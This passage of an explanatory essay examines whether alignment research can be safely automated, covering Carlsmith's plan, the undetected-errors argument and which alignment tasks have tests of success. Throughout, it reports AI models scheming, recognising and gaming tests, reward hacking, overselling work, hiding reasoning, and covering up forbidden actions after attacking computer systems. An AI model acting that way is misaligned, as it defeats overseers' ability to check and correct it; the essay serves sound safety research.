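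### Automating empirical research first

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, because people can evaluate it best. Developers would then use large amounts of this research to improve both kinds of evaluation, and rely on the improved methods when they automate conceptual research.

Carlsmith suggests experiments that automated researchers could run along the way. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to rediscover them with its help. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and find people who fail to notice them, then test whether AI assistance helps them do so. A model trained only on data up to a certain date could practise forecasting events that have since happened. In each case, the experimenters know something that the people or models being tested do not,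 so they can measure whether a method works.

Carlsmith argues that using AI to make AI trustworthy need not be circular. Developers could build an AI system that does physics without first making great advances in physics, so they may also be able to build one that does conceptual alignment research without first solving the deepest conceptual problems. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic, but accepts that a safety case for such a system is itself partly a conceptual project. People would therefore have to make at least one difficult overall safety assessment before they had the tools meant to make such assessments easier.

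Commercial pressure should help with some of this. Models that flatter or cheat are also a nuisance to companies that want to automate software development or drug discovery, so many people will be working on the problem. But Carlsmith sees limits to this help. Developers can usually repeat a failed training run, but they may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case. A solution developed for biology could also arrive too late to help with alignment.

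### Failures that Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith thinks the plan has "a real shot", but describes many ways it could fail. AI-assisted evaluation may not extend very far. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems debated it in front of them. Human experts might be in much the same position with research far beyond their own abilities. This is less of a worry for an alignment MVP, which only needs to match the best people.

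Experiments on evaluation methods are also hardest to run in the fields that most resemble conceptual alignment research, because those fields have fewer agreed answers to test against. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback.

Scheming would make all of this harder, because a scheming model could behave well on every task that people can check, making its record on those tasks misleading. Carlsmith hopes that early automated researchers will not scheme, or that developers will be able to detect and prevent it. The remaining option is to get useful research out of models that may be scheming, which Carlsmith finds frightening. This would require very strong checks on the research itself, so it is more plausible for empirical than for conceptual work.

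Carlsmith's only answer to the danger that developers will give automated research too few resources is that they must make the investment. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also thinks that much depends on effort. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

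Carlsmith nevertheless wants developers to try very hard to make automation work. The alternatives are that alignment turns out to be easy, that powerful AI takes a long time to arrive, that the world agrees to a long pause, or that scientists learn to run copies of human brains on computers. Carlsmith does not think it is wise to count on any of them.

### Is judging easier when experts disagree?

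Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation is clearly true of some problems. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computation, but anyone with a calculator can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Simon's well-structured problems have this kind of definite test.

Conceptual alignment research is often hard to evaluate. Carlsmith cites a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is very pessimistic about alignment. Yudkowsky said that people in the effective altruism movement had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher, and still couldn't work out who was right, even though both were honest. He expected them to do no better with arguments from AI systems that might be lying.

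Leike's point that poor judgement would also hold back human research is fair, but it gives no reason to think that people's judgement is good enough. His argument also leaves out an advantage of human research noted by Carlsmith, which is that people often have good evidence that their colleagues are trying to do good research rather than merely to win approval. They may have less such evidence about an AI system, and would then need to check its work more carefully.

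Experts can agree about the quality of research while disagreeing about its conclusions. Philosophers still argue about free will, but they often agree on which papers make a new or forceful argument. Carlsmith thinks this could help people train AI systems to do conceptual research at the level of the best human experts. This agreement is less useful for an overall safety assessment, because if two excellent papers reach opposite conclusions about whether the next model is scheming, the developer still has to know which one is right.

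The experience of Wen and colleagues suggests that the claim holds when results can be scored. They spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them on their own. However, they were not especially good at predicting which ideas would succeed. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work, but the researchers could use the score to tell afterwards which ones had.

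This also limits the value of choosing the best of a million ideas. A larger pool helps people find a good idea if they can test ideas reliably, but if they are too easily impressed by elegant theories, it also gives them more theories that are elegant but wrong. Empirical research is easier to judge, which is a good reason to start with it but a weak reason to expect that people can oversee conceptual research in the same way.

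### Do experiments produce the tools that conceptual work needs?

Some precedents are encouraging. Researchers discussed deceptive AI and ways to oversee advanced systems largely in theory until models became capable enough for experiments. Even Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because people can see the results and check that they are good.

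Progress on fuzzy tasks has been less encouraging. Leike reported that Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, which aims to help people judge work they could not reliably judge alone, focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but did not get very far. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks the researchers had answers for did not benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had little to improve.

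If that is right, it points to a general difficulty with Carlsmith's plan. Researchers need tasks with known answers to test an evaluation method, but those tasks may differ from the ones where they most need it. The physics example has the same weakness, because success at level 2 is good evidence about level 3 only if the model approaches both in the same way, and people have to judge whether it will.

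Existing tools have also missed serious problems. In January 2026, Leike called automated auditing the best alignment metric available, though a very imperfect one. Later that year, Anthropic admitted in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment as severe as what it later found. The company then added tests for the behaviour it had missed, including a hacking exercise that a model can complete only by going beyond what it is allowed to do.

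Empirical researchers are supposed to learn from failures in this way, and the new tests should make the same failure easier to catch. But Anthropic added them only after the failure had occurred. Anthropic notes in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that researchers can measure common alignment failures, such as deception, but that measuring the success of alignment research remains very hard. A model could pass tests for every known failure and still have one that nobody has thought to test for.

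Empirical research has produced useful tools, but there is not yet much evidence that they work for the conceptual questions that matter most. Carlsmith leaves open how much such tools will help with those questions. The later stages of the plan depend on the answer, but the case for automating empirical work does not, because that work is valuable in itself.

### Comparing AI systems with human researchers

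Supporters of automation can reply that people already do alignment research without agreed criteria. Human researchers choose projects, interpret ambiguous results and decide when they have enough evidence, and they often disagree with one another. It would be unreasonable to require agreed criteria only of AI researchers. On this view, AI systems should take over when they can do the work at least as well as the best human researchers.

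Leike's goal of a model "as good as us" and Carlsmith's definition of an alignment MVP both set this standard. Carlsmith adds that evaluators only need to be able to get research of top human quality from AI systems capable of it. They don't have to identify the truth at the start, because those systems can then do much more research to find it.

An internal test at Anthropic, described by Ojha in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, suggests how such a comparison might work. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had gone somewhat off course, showed Claude models each session up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude model then compared their suggestions with what the person had done. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 as better in 51% of cases in November 2025, and the suggestion from the newer Mythos Preview as better in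 64% by April 2026.

These results suggest that the models were improving, although a Claude model may favour the kind of answer other Claude models give. They do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company chose moments when a person could have done better.

The human standard is a good reply to the claim that the lack of an agreed test alone rules out automation. It is hard to apply, though, because someone has to decide what counts as top human performance. Carlsmith raises this problem and notes that every science has it, since some people reject even well-established physics. Physicists can ignore people who think the Earth is flat, but in alignment the experts whose work would set the standard disagree with each other.

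AI systems that match the best human researchers may also not be good enough. Carlsmith worries that today's disagreements about alignment could persist even after vastly more human-quality research, in which case some of the people making critical decisions could easily remain wrong. If neither people nor AI systems can reliably tell whether the next system is safe, developers can still decline to deploy it.

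## The case that errors would go undetected

Declining to deploy a system only helps if the developer knows that something is wrong with it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that undetected errors could keep the developer from finding out. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can safely measure directly whether a very capable agent is aligned, so researchers have to study alignment proxies.
2. Judging what the proxies show about the agent is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, so people tend to get it wrong in systematic ways.
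3. Agents that learn from these flawed judgements will produce work that looks right to reviewers, including errors that reviewers are unlikely to catch.
4. In most sciences, further research and practical experience eventually expose such errors. In alignment, they may come to light only after the developer has deployed a misaligned agent.
5. An overall safety assessment could therefore survive extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong.

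### Where the errors would come from

Researchers who want to make AI more capable can usually measure what they are trying to improve. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. Alignment researchers can do the same with an honesty test, but they also have to decide whether a good score is evidence that a far more capable model would be honest when lying would benefit it.

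A measurement can be accurate and repeatable without measuring what researchers think it does. A commenter on the version of Carlsmith's essay posted to the forum LessWrong gives an example from neuroscience. The commenter wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemical signals they release, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only have reproduced both numbers, so someone had to think of a possible explanation before anyone could test it. According to the commenter, the shorter figure measured how quickly the chemicals cleared the gap between cells, which the experimenters mistook for reabsorption.

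The same commenter noticed a difficulty with asking an AI system to find such mistakes. A person can usually check an answer that names an important idea missing from a paper, but has no comparable way to confirm that nothing is missing when the answer is that the paper looks good.

Training can make this worse. An agent that learns from human feedback learns to produce what its reviewers approve of, which on hard-to-supervise tasks will include some mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, who made the undetected-errors argument with three co-authors, described a similar effect in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program trained to play the board game Go against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, then loses badly to a stronger player. Irving, who has played Go at a good amateur level, said that he also gets worse if he plays too many weak opponents.

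Bowkis and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as agents improve. More capable agents can design more elaborate experiments, which take more effort to evaluate. The next agent will also have more ways to misbehave, so researchers will have more to test for. One possibility is gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it.

### How other sciences recover from bad judgement

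Bowkis and colleagues think science has progressed because researchers build on one another's hypotheses, discover that some fail, and revise them. They do not think that scientists in fields other than alignment have especially good judgement.

For decades, physicists across the field wrongly believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. If they had been right, the Earth's motion through the aether should have affected measurements of the speed of light in different directions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect and failed to find it. Einstein's special relativity later explained the result without an aether. The mistake did little harm beyond wasted effort, and physicists could keep experimenting until they discovered it.

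This process works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology, and a field can lose credibility as well as gain it. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay says that supporters of plate tectonics could keep collecting evidence until their opponents had to give in, whereas philosophers have no such way to eliminate a bad idea. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment research could be mostly right or mostly wrong at any given time, and that researchers might be unable to tell which.

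Alignment researchers cannot count on a second attempt if a powerful agent turns out to be misaligned after deployment. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this is the general problem with automating alignment, since researchers in most other fields can arrange to get more than one attempt. He added that alignment researchers are not strictly limited to one attempt, because they can learn from current models. But a superintelligence may behave differently from those models, and researchers would have to understand the difference in advance.

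### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss. To show that automation would make this problem worse, Bowkis and colleagues need reasons to think people would miss more of an AI system's mistakes. One of several reasons they give is that copies of the same model may all make the same mistake.

The first is the pressure to win approval. Human researchers also want reviewers to like their work, but training can apply this pressure much more strongly. Each round of feedback discourages only the errors that reviewers notice. Over time the agent's work may look cleaner even if its conclusions are no more reliable, so finding few errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

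Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file scheming_test.py. If the model being tested can see the file name, it can infer the test's purpose and behave well. The result would then be reassuring but reveal little about how the model behaves when it does not expect a test. The mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but a reviewer might not check the file name because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose it.

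Models can pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text, so the wording of a scenario might reveal that another model wrote it as a test. A reviewer can see a revealing file name, but could read every line of such a scenario without noticing anything wrong.

Reviewers would also miss errors simply because there is so much research to check. Suppose each paper contains one serious error and reviewers catch 95% of them. About one error would remain in 20 papers, and about 100 would remain in 2,000. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share if they were under pressure to approve large amounts of AI-generated work quickly. If agents begin to design their own metrics, a flaw in one metric will also affect all the later research that relies on it.

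Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or depend on patterns that a model has picked up from more data than any person could read. A commenter on a note by Charlie Griffin (2026), *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares governments and company executives to the US Army officers who had to trust physicists' calculations about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The officers could rely on human experts who understood the calculations, but there might be no human experts who understand a sufficiently alien alignment argument.

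Alignment may not need arguments that people cannot judge. According to *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), Carlsmith thinks people could check safety cases reasonably well by using independent lines of evidence, while others suspect this works only if aligning a superintelligence requires no superhuman argument. Carlsmith's approach could let people reach a sound conclusion by combining many results they understand. But if the sceptics are right and alignment does require a superhuman argument, someone will eventually have to accept a conclusion without being able to judge the reasoning behind it.

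### Is capability research inherently easier to automate?

Capability researchers also make fuzzy judgements, for instance about which ideas are worth trying, but their mistakes eventually affect something they can measure. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that the outermost measures of capability are fairly objective, such as revenue from AI or, later, the world's production of chips and electricity, while the outermost measure of alignment is human judgement, which may be faulty. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to improve capabilities. The commenter therefore thinks capability research may be inherently easier to automate, in which case working harder on automating alignment would not remove the disadvantage.

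Carlsmith replied that this was very possible. He and the commenter agreed that it strengthens the case for laws and norms that hold back capability research.

Griffin, writing for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, makes the comparison more precise by separating how direct feedback is from how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give results that don't carry over to people. Researchers in any field have to trade directness against safety when they choose tests.

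Griffin thinks capability researchers have a good range of tasks for training an AI system to be economically productive. They could reward it for making money with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and finally for increasing a company's value by any legal means. Each task gives more direct feedback than the one before and carries more financial and legal risk, but even a developer who went straight to the last could probably survive several failures. Alignment researchers may have no similar sequence. At one extreme, they would deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. At the other, they might reward research for looking good to human evaluators, a signal that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Griffin thinks automated alignment research's ability to keep up with capability research depends largely on whether anyone can find useful tasks between these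 extremes.

Capability research is hard even with an objective measure, because revenue may arrive long after a research decision, and researchers can't tell from revenue alone which decision produced it. Carlsmith's point about commercial pressure also applies here, since an AI system that overlooks important ideas will be less useful for capability research. This reply is convincing for failures that customers would notice, but less convincing for a hidden objective that a model pursues only once it has enough power, since the model could earn plenty of revenue before then.

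The claim is also relative, so alignment research could be harder to automate than capability research and still be possible to automate. Griffin notes that what matters is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before developers reach that level. If researchers are likely to be late, slowing capability research would help even if nothing could make alignment research easier.

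### Can anyone safely automate the evaluation of values?

A more sweeping objection rests on the difference between applying a standard and deciding what the standard should be. Suppose a medical chatbot leaves a frightening statistic out of its answer to an anxious patient. Given a definition of deception, an AI judge could assess thousands of such answers, and people could check a sample of its decisions. But if the AI system's task is to write the definition, people can check the result only against their own sense of what deception is. They might trust the system if they knew it had good values, but to establish that, they would need the kind of standard they had asked it to write. On this view, people can never safely automate the evaluation of values.

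Africa is less categorical, but also thinks this kind of work will be slow to automate. One example is defining "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well to hide its real aims, precisely enough to be confident that a test measures the right thing. In March 2026, Africa expected that AI systems could help by suggesting, say, 20 definitions, but that for at least the next 18 months people would still have to judge which one captured the concern.

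The circularity is real, but the objection would also rule out many decisions that people already entrust to one another. Judges and officials apply vague principles to cases that nobody foresaw, often without an independent standard for the right answer. Societies accept this partly because the decisions are fairly predictable, someone is accountable for them, and others can overturn them. People could let AI systems refine definitions of misbehaviour under similar conditions, provided that they could notice and correct bad decisions, which would be difficult if the errors are hard to detect.

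Another reason to keep people in charge of such standards is that, as with Rittel and Webber's freeway, skill at producing a solution does not give anyone the authority to decide what other people should want. This limits what developers should hand over, however accurate AI systems become, but AI systems could still research how to meet standards that people have chosen.

### Which parts of the argument have support?

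Few people dispute that researchers currently have to rely on proxies. This could change if tools for reading a model's internal activity could reveal its objectives directly, but none can do that yet.

Experts disagree about how to interpret proxies, which is also good evidence that the task is fuzzy. The claim that human judgement is systematically flawed has weaker support. Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on the history of science, citing the aether, which is remembered because physicists turned out to be wrong about it. One such case cannot show how often expert communities err, or whether alignment researchers are making a shared mistake now. Disagreement shows that some experts are wrong, but their errors might point in different directions, in which case combining their opinions would help.

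Current models sometimes oversell incomplete work or cheat on tests, and they appear to do so more on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can catch many of these errors fairly easily. This evidence shows that training leaves many errors in place, but it does not yet show that those errors are concentrated where reviewers cannot see them.

Undetected errors are difficult to study because researchers can't count errors they haven't found. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent plant errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. The results would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses. But planted errors may differ from accidental ones, so the exercise would not establish how often accidental errors go undetected.

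The reasons for expecting AI errors to be harder to find than human ones are plausible but mostly untested. The revealing file name, for example, is hypothetical. Automated research could also be easier to review in some ways. If a developer records every command an agent runs, reviewers can see more of its work than they usually see of a colleague's, and they can rerun an experiment without waiting months for another laboratory. Whether these advantages outweigh the drawbacks is an empirical question.

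The claim about unsafe feedback is strongest for superintelligence. With weaker systems, developers learn from failures, as Anthropic did when it added tests for misbehaviour that its audits had missed. How well those lessons apply to more capable systems depends partly on how smoothly capabilities increase. One reader of Griffin's note was reassured by the small gaps between successive models. If each agent closely resembles the last, what researchers learn from one should remain useful for the next.

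Irving is less reassured. He told 80,000 Hours that companies have tried very hard to stop models from reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task), but that deployed models still do it. Developers can iterate on this problem fairly safely, so their limited success suggests that safe iteration is not always enough to fix a problem.

### Does the argument rule out hand-off?

Most of the argument would apply even if people did all the research. Human researchers also rely on proxies, misjudge what they show, and cannot safely test a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues say that undetected errors would occur whether people or AI agents did the work. Having people do the research would therefore not make a safety assessment trustworthy. The case for preferring human researchers depends on the claim that AI errors are harder to find, which is among the least tested parts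 of the argument.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must be able to do hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks reliably before developers hand over alignment research to them, because nobody can count on correcting the errors afterwards. One of the two leading proposals for achieving this is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. The other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check. Both have unsolved problems, and Bowkis and colleagues think that solving them would make automated research more likely to produce trustworthy results.

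This argument therefore counts against hand-off before such methods exist. It gives developers little reason to stop using agents for work that people can verify, as long as people watch for the small judgements inside that work. But it means that success at verifiable work is not enough to justify making agents responsible for the overall safety assessment.

Irving's own plans fit this reading. He has co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that plans to invest heavily in automating alignment research. He expects mathematical theory to be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development is now, and that a careful analysis would probably show the slowdown should have started earlier.

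## Which parts of alignment research have a test of success

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but most other alignment tasks have weaker tests, and a few have none. Cotton-Barratt sorts alignment tasks into empirical research, conceptual research, and direct alignment work, which means making a particular AI system more aligned. For example, investigating which training examples make models more honest is empirical research, while searching one model's training data for examples that reward lying is direct work.

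People who run alignment experiments usually design the metrics too, and Cotton-Barratt thinks this is often the hardest part of the job. When discussing automation, however, Cotton-Barratt groups metric design with conceptual research. Running alignment experiments takes much the same skills as AI capabilities research, so developers who automate one will have automated most of the other. They could do so without automating the choice of metrics, which lacks a "verifiable signal" of progress. Agents may therefore be able to improve scores long before they can judge which metrics are worth using, and Cotton-Barratt wants people to put more effort into specifying what the agents should measure.

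The table below covers ten common tasks, roughly in order from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Task | Is there a test? | Who accepts it? | What does it leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof | Yes. A computer can check every step of a formal proof. | Nearly all mathematicians. | Whether the theorem's definitions fit real AI systems. |
| Coding an experiment | Mostly. The code should run, pass its own tests and give similar results when someone reruns it. | Most researchers. | Whether the experiment answers the question that prompted it. |
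| Raising a benchmark score | Yes, the score itself. | Everyone can agree that the score rose, but not always that the model improved. | Whether the model is better aligned or merely better at the benchmark. |
| Auditing behaviour | In one direction. Misbehaviour reveals a problem, but good behaviour does not rule one out. | Most researchers accept clear cases of misbehaviour. | Behaviour nobody looked for, and behaviour the model changes when it recognises a test. |
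| Interpreting a model's internals | Partly. An explanation should predict what the model does, or help find a flaw that researchers planted. | Specialists, who disagree about which methods to trust. | Whether a different explanation would fit equally well. |
| Eliciting what a model knows | Only when people already know the answer. | Most researchers, for those questions. | Anything the model knows and people do not. |
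| Designing an evaluation | Partly. It should tell apart models that researchers know to be different. | Experts often disagree about what an evaluation measures. | Whether it still works on a model whose alignment is unknown. |
| Choosing a research direction | Not at the time. Later results may show that the choice was a good one. | Nobody can settle the matter in advance. | What the rejected directions would have produced. |
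| Making an overall safety assessment | Not a safe one, if the system could do serious harm. | Developers and reviewers accept particular assessments, but have no agreed standard. | Errors that run through all of the evidence. |
| Saying what "aligned" means | No. | Nobody has the authority to decide for everyone. | The people whose values the chosen definition ignores. |

Cotton-Barratt's categories do not exactly separate research that has a test of success from research that doesn't. Proving a theorem about AI agents is theoretical and so belongs with conceptual research, but it has the best test in the table. Direct work has no test of its own. An engineer who cleans up training data judges the result by the model's later behaviour, so that judgement has the same limits as audits and benchmarks.

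Cotton-Barratt imagines taking direct work much further by having an AI system reflect on its own training and choose the updates that would make it better aligned. This could use the system's full intelligence. But the system would already have to be honest with itself and sincerely concerned about being aligned, and establishing that first would require something very like an overall safety assessment.

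### What scores and audits miss

Research on "unlearning" tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. Researchers often measure success by how badly the model does afterwards on a benchmark of hazardous questions. This test is clear, but a low score doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined individual neurons in models after unlearning and found that most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

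An agent rewarded for lowering the benchmark score would have counted these methods as successes. Whether they are depends on their purpose. Hiding knowledge may stop a casual user from getting at it, but it offers less protection against an attacker who can download the model and retrain it. Someone has to decide which of these situations the score should represent.

Audits have a different weakness, because a model can behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. After interpretability researchers identified and subtracted a pattern in the model's internal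 activity that represented this awareness, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The original result was precise and probably repeatable, but it mostly measured the model's ability to spot a test. The true rate may not be 8% either, because the researchers suppressed only part of the model's awareness that it was being tested. They could correct the test only because they suspected a flaw, and they might have taken a fall to, say, 3% for ordinary progress.

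Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, sees a similar asymmetry in that field. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, although "failure to do so tells us little". One clear example is enough to show that a model sometimes deceives people, but to show that it never would, researchers would need to know that they had looked in all the right places.

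This matters most for a model that could do great harm but generally behaves well in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes this case but does not settle what would make people comfortable deploying such a model widely. It notes that current measurements capture fairly superficial properties. It says researchers would also like to know whether a model behaves well "for the right reason", and they have to look inside the model to find out.

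### Explaining what happens inside a model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. That analysis compared many small regions without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the signal in some of them matched the photographs by chance. If someone tests 1,000 unrelated signals at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look meaningful.

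*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem. Several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random settings, which have not learned anything for the explanations to describe. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. This would give interpretability a better test, although researchers would still have to think of the right alternatives.

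Some newer methods come with a score that AI systems can optimise. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives numbers recording the model's internal activity at some point and describes them in ordinary words. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the score.

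The score does not directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which a misleading sentence carried all the information needed for a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence. The descriptions became more informative during training, and other interpretability methods supported examples from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, including cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with the descriptions also did better than agents without them at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

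The last of these is the strongest test, because the experimenters already know what is wrong with the model. Shone and Dunlap likewise used neurons to help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had trained into models. But a planted flaw might be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and an auditor who finds it still doesn't know how many other flaws remain. Africa therefore classes working out what an internal feature represents as open-ended technical work, even when the methods are familiar.

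### When only the model knows the answer

Researchers would also like to find out what a model knows when they cannot check its answers themselves. Training makes this difficult. Anthropic describes the problem using two rewards. R is the reward a model gets from human graders, and R\* is the reward it would get from graders who were always right. Nobody has access to R\*. The difference between them,

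R − R\*

is the graders' error. A model that understands people well enough to predict this error can learn to exploit it.

One hope is that honest answers have something in common inside the model, which would let researchers recognise an answer the model believes even when they don't know whether it is correct. They can test such a detector on questions whose answers they know, but on those questions the model usually believes what people believe. A detector that had learned to recognise what people believe would also pass this test, and would fail only on the questions people need it for.

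Designing an evaluation poses the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues contrast predicting the results of existing honesty tests with designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The predictions are easy to score, because someone can run the tests and compare the results. To score the experiment in the same way, researchers would already need to know which models are honest. Trying the experiment on deliberately dishonest models helps only if researchers judge those models to be representative.

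An overall safety assessment combines many such judgements, and can be wrong even if each study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent initially has a 50% chance of scheming and that, if the theory is right, each study independently clears every agent that is not scheming and half of those that are. If all ten studies clear the agent, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case all ten studies would clear any agent, the probability is about 9%.

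In principle, people could test assessors by comparing their predictions with what happened. But testing an estimate as low as 1% would take hundreds of comparable systems, far more than developers have. Someone would also need to find out afterwards which systems had been scheming, and a system that schemed well might not be caught.

### A goal that changed during the work

Researchers choosing a direction may also change their goals. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how the components work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the year to December 2026 the team moved towards research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

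Part of the reason was that the models had changed. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to understand why. Models were also becoming better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who rely on its written reasoning may miss more. This made it more urgent to monitor what happens inside a model.

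Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, partly because progress had disappointed them. They now prefer problems that give empirical feedback, such as working out the hidden goal of a deliberately flawed model.

Each team had to judge its old goal by weighing slow progress against more pressing needs, because no experiment could have shown that the goal was wrong. An automated researcher scored on how much of a network it had explained might have kept raising that score after the reasons for caring about it had weakened.

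This change of goal would not have surprised Simon, since the architect in his example also revises the design as new information arrives. The teams' broader purpose, making AI safer, stayed the same. But the new goal is easier to test partly because it is more modest. A team can show that a monitor catches certain kinds of bad behaviour without knowing what else the model might be doing, which a complete understanding of the model would have helped reveal.

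### Is alignment a wicked problem?

Several writers have applied Rittel and Webber's term "wicked problem" to AI. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks with recognising AI safety as one. The post compares alignment to marriage, parenting and international relations, which people have to keep managing and never solve. One commenter agrees that alignment is wicked but argues that a system good at managing and negotiating on people's behalf would be the solution.

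Rittel and Webber's ten properties of wicked problems fit alignment only in part. Alignment as a whole has no definitive formulation, because people who disagree about which values an AI system should serve also disagree about what the problem is. Whether a particular model is scheming is a much more definite problem, and it has a true or false answer, whereas choices about values are better or worse, as Rittel and Webber said of planning.

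The lack of an immediate or ultimate test is a serious problem for very capable systems. Good behaviour in its first year would not prove that a system was safe, because a scheming system might be waiting for a better opportunity. Many smaller tasks do have an immediate test, as the table shows. They also have natural stopping points, which the research as a whole lacks.

Researchers can repeat most alignment experiments on current models, but developers get only one chance to deploy a system that could do irreversible harm. Alignment researchers, like other scientists, can publish hypotheses that turn out to be false, but a developer who relies on one to deploy a dangerous system has much less excuse. These responsibilities are harder to separate if one AI system both does the research and decides that the evidence is sufficient for deployment.

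Whether each alignment problem is essentially unique depends on how much models change. Lessons often carry over from one model to the next, but a single difference in Sonnet 4.5 made the existing tests misleading. Rittel and Webber describe the same risk for a planner who copies another city's subway, since one difference between the cities can make the design unsuitable.

Alignment researchers can also explain the same behaviour in several ways, and each explanation suggests a different response. If a model behaves perfectly because it has good values, the developer might deploy it, but if it does so only because it recognised the test, the developer needs a new test. Alignment researchers have an advantage over people who study street crime, because they can sometimes change what happens inside a model and see which explanation still fits, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

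The remaining two properties do little to distinguish alignment from other fields. Nobody can list every possible solution to an alignment problem, or every possible approach to a hard theorem. A model's misbehaviour may be a symptom of a deeper problem, such as a training task that rewards cheating, which may in turn result from commercial pressure to finish quickly. Engineers investigating a leaking roof also look for deeper causes, and they can do so with existing methods.

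Alignment research therefore does not meet the strict standard Peters used, which requires all ten properties. It might meet a looser standard, but the label would then cover both a factual question about one model and a political question about everyone's future, which lack a test for different reasons.

### Hidden answers and disputed answers

A given model either is or isn't scheming, but nobody can safely observe which. People may not agree on whose values a model should serve, however much they learn about the model.

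The forum post considers several candidates for the values an AI should follow. A model that serves each user's wishes may help people do harm, while one that serves shareholders may put profit above everyone else's interests. Following the will of the majority can oppress minorities. Leaving the decision to developers would impose the values of a small and unrepresentative group. Another candidate is an objective morality that an advanced AI might discover. If there is one, the question of which values to follow has a true answer, but people could not check what the AI told them and would have to assume that it was already aligned.

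In Simon's terms, the question about scheming has a definite criterion but no practicable way to apply it. Better measuring tools could provide one. For the question about values, those tools would have nothing definite to measure, because that question lacks a definite criterion.

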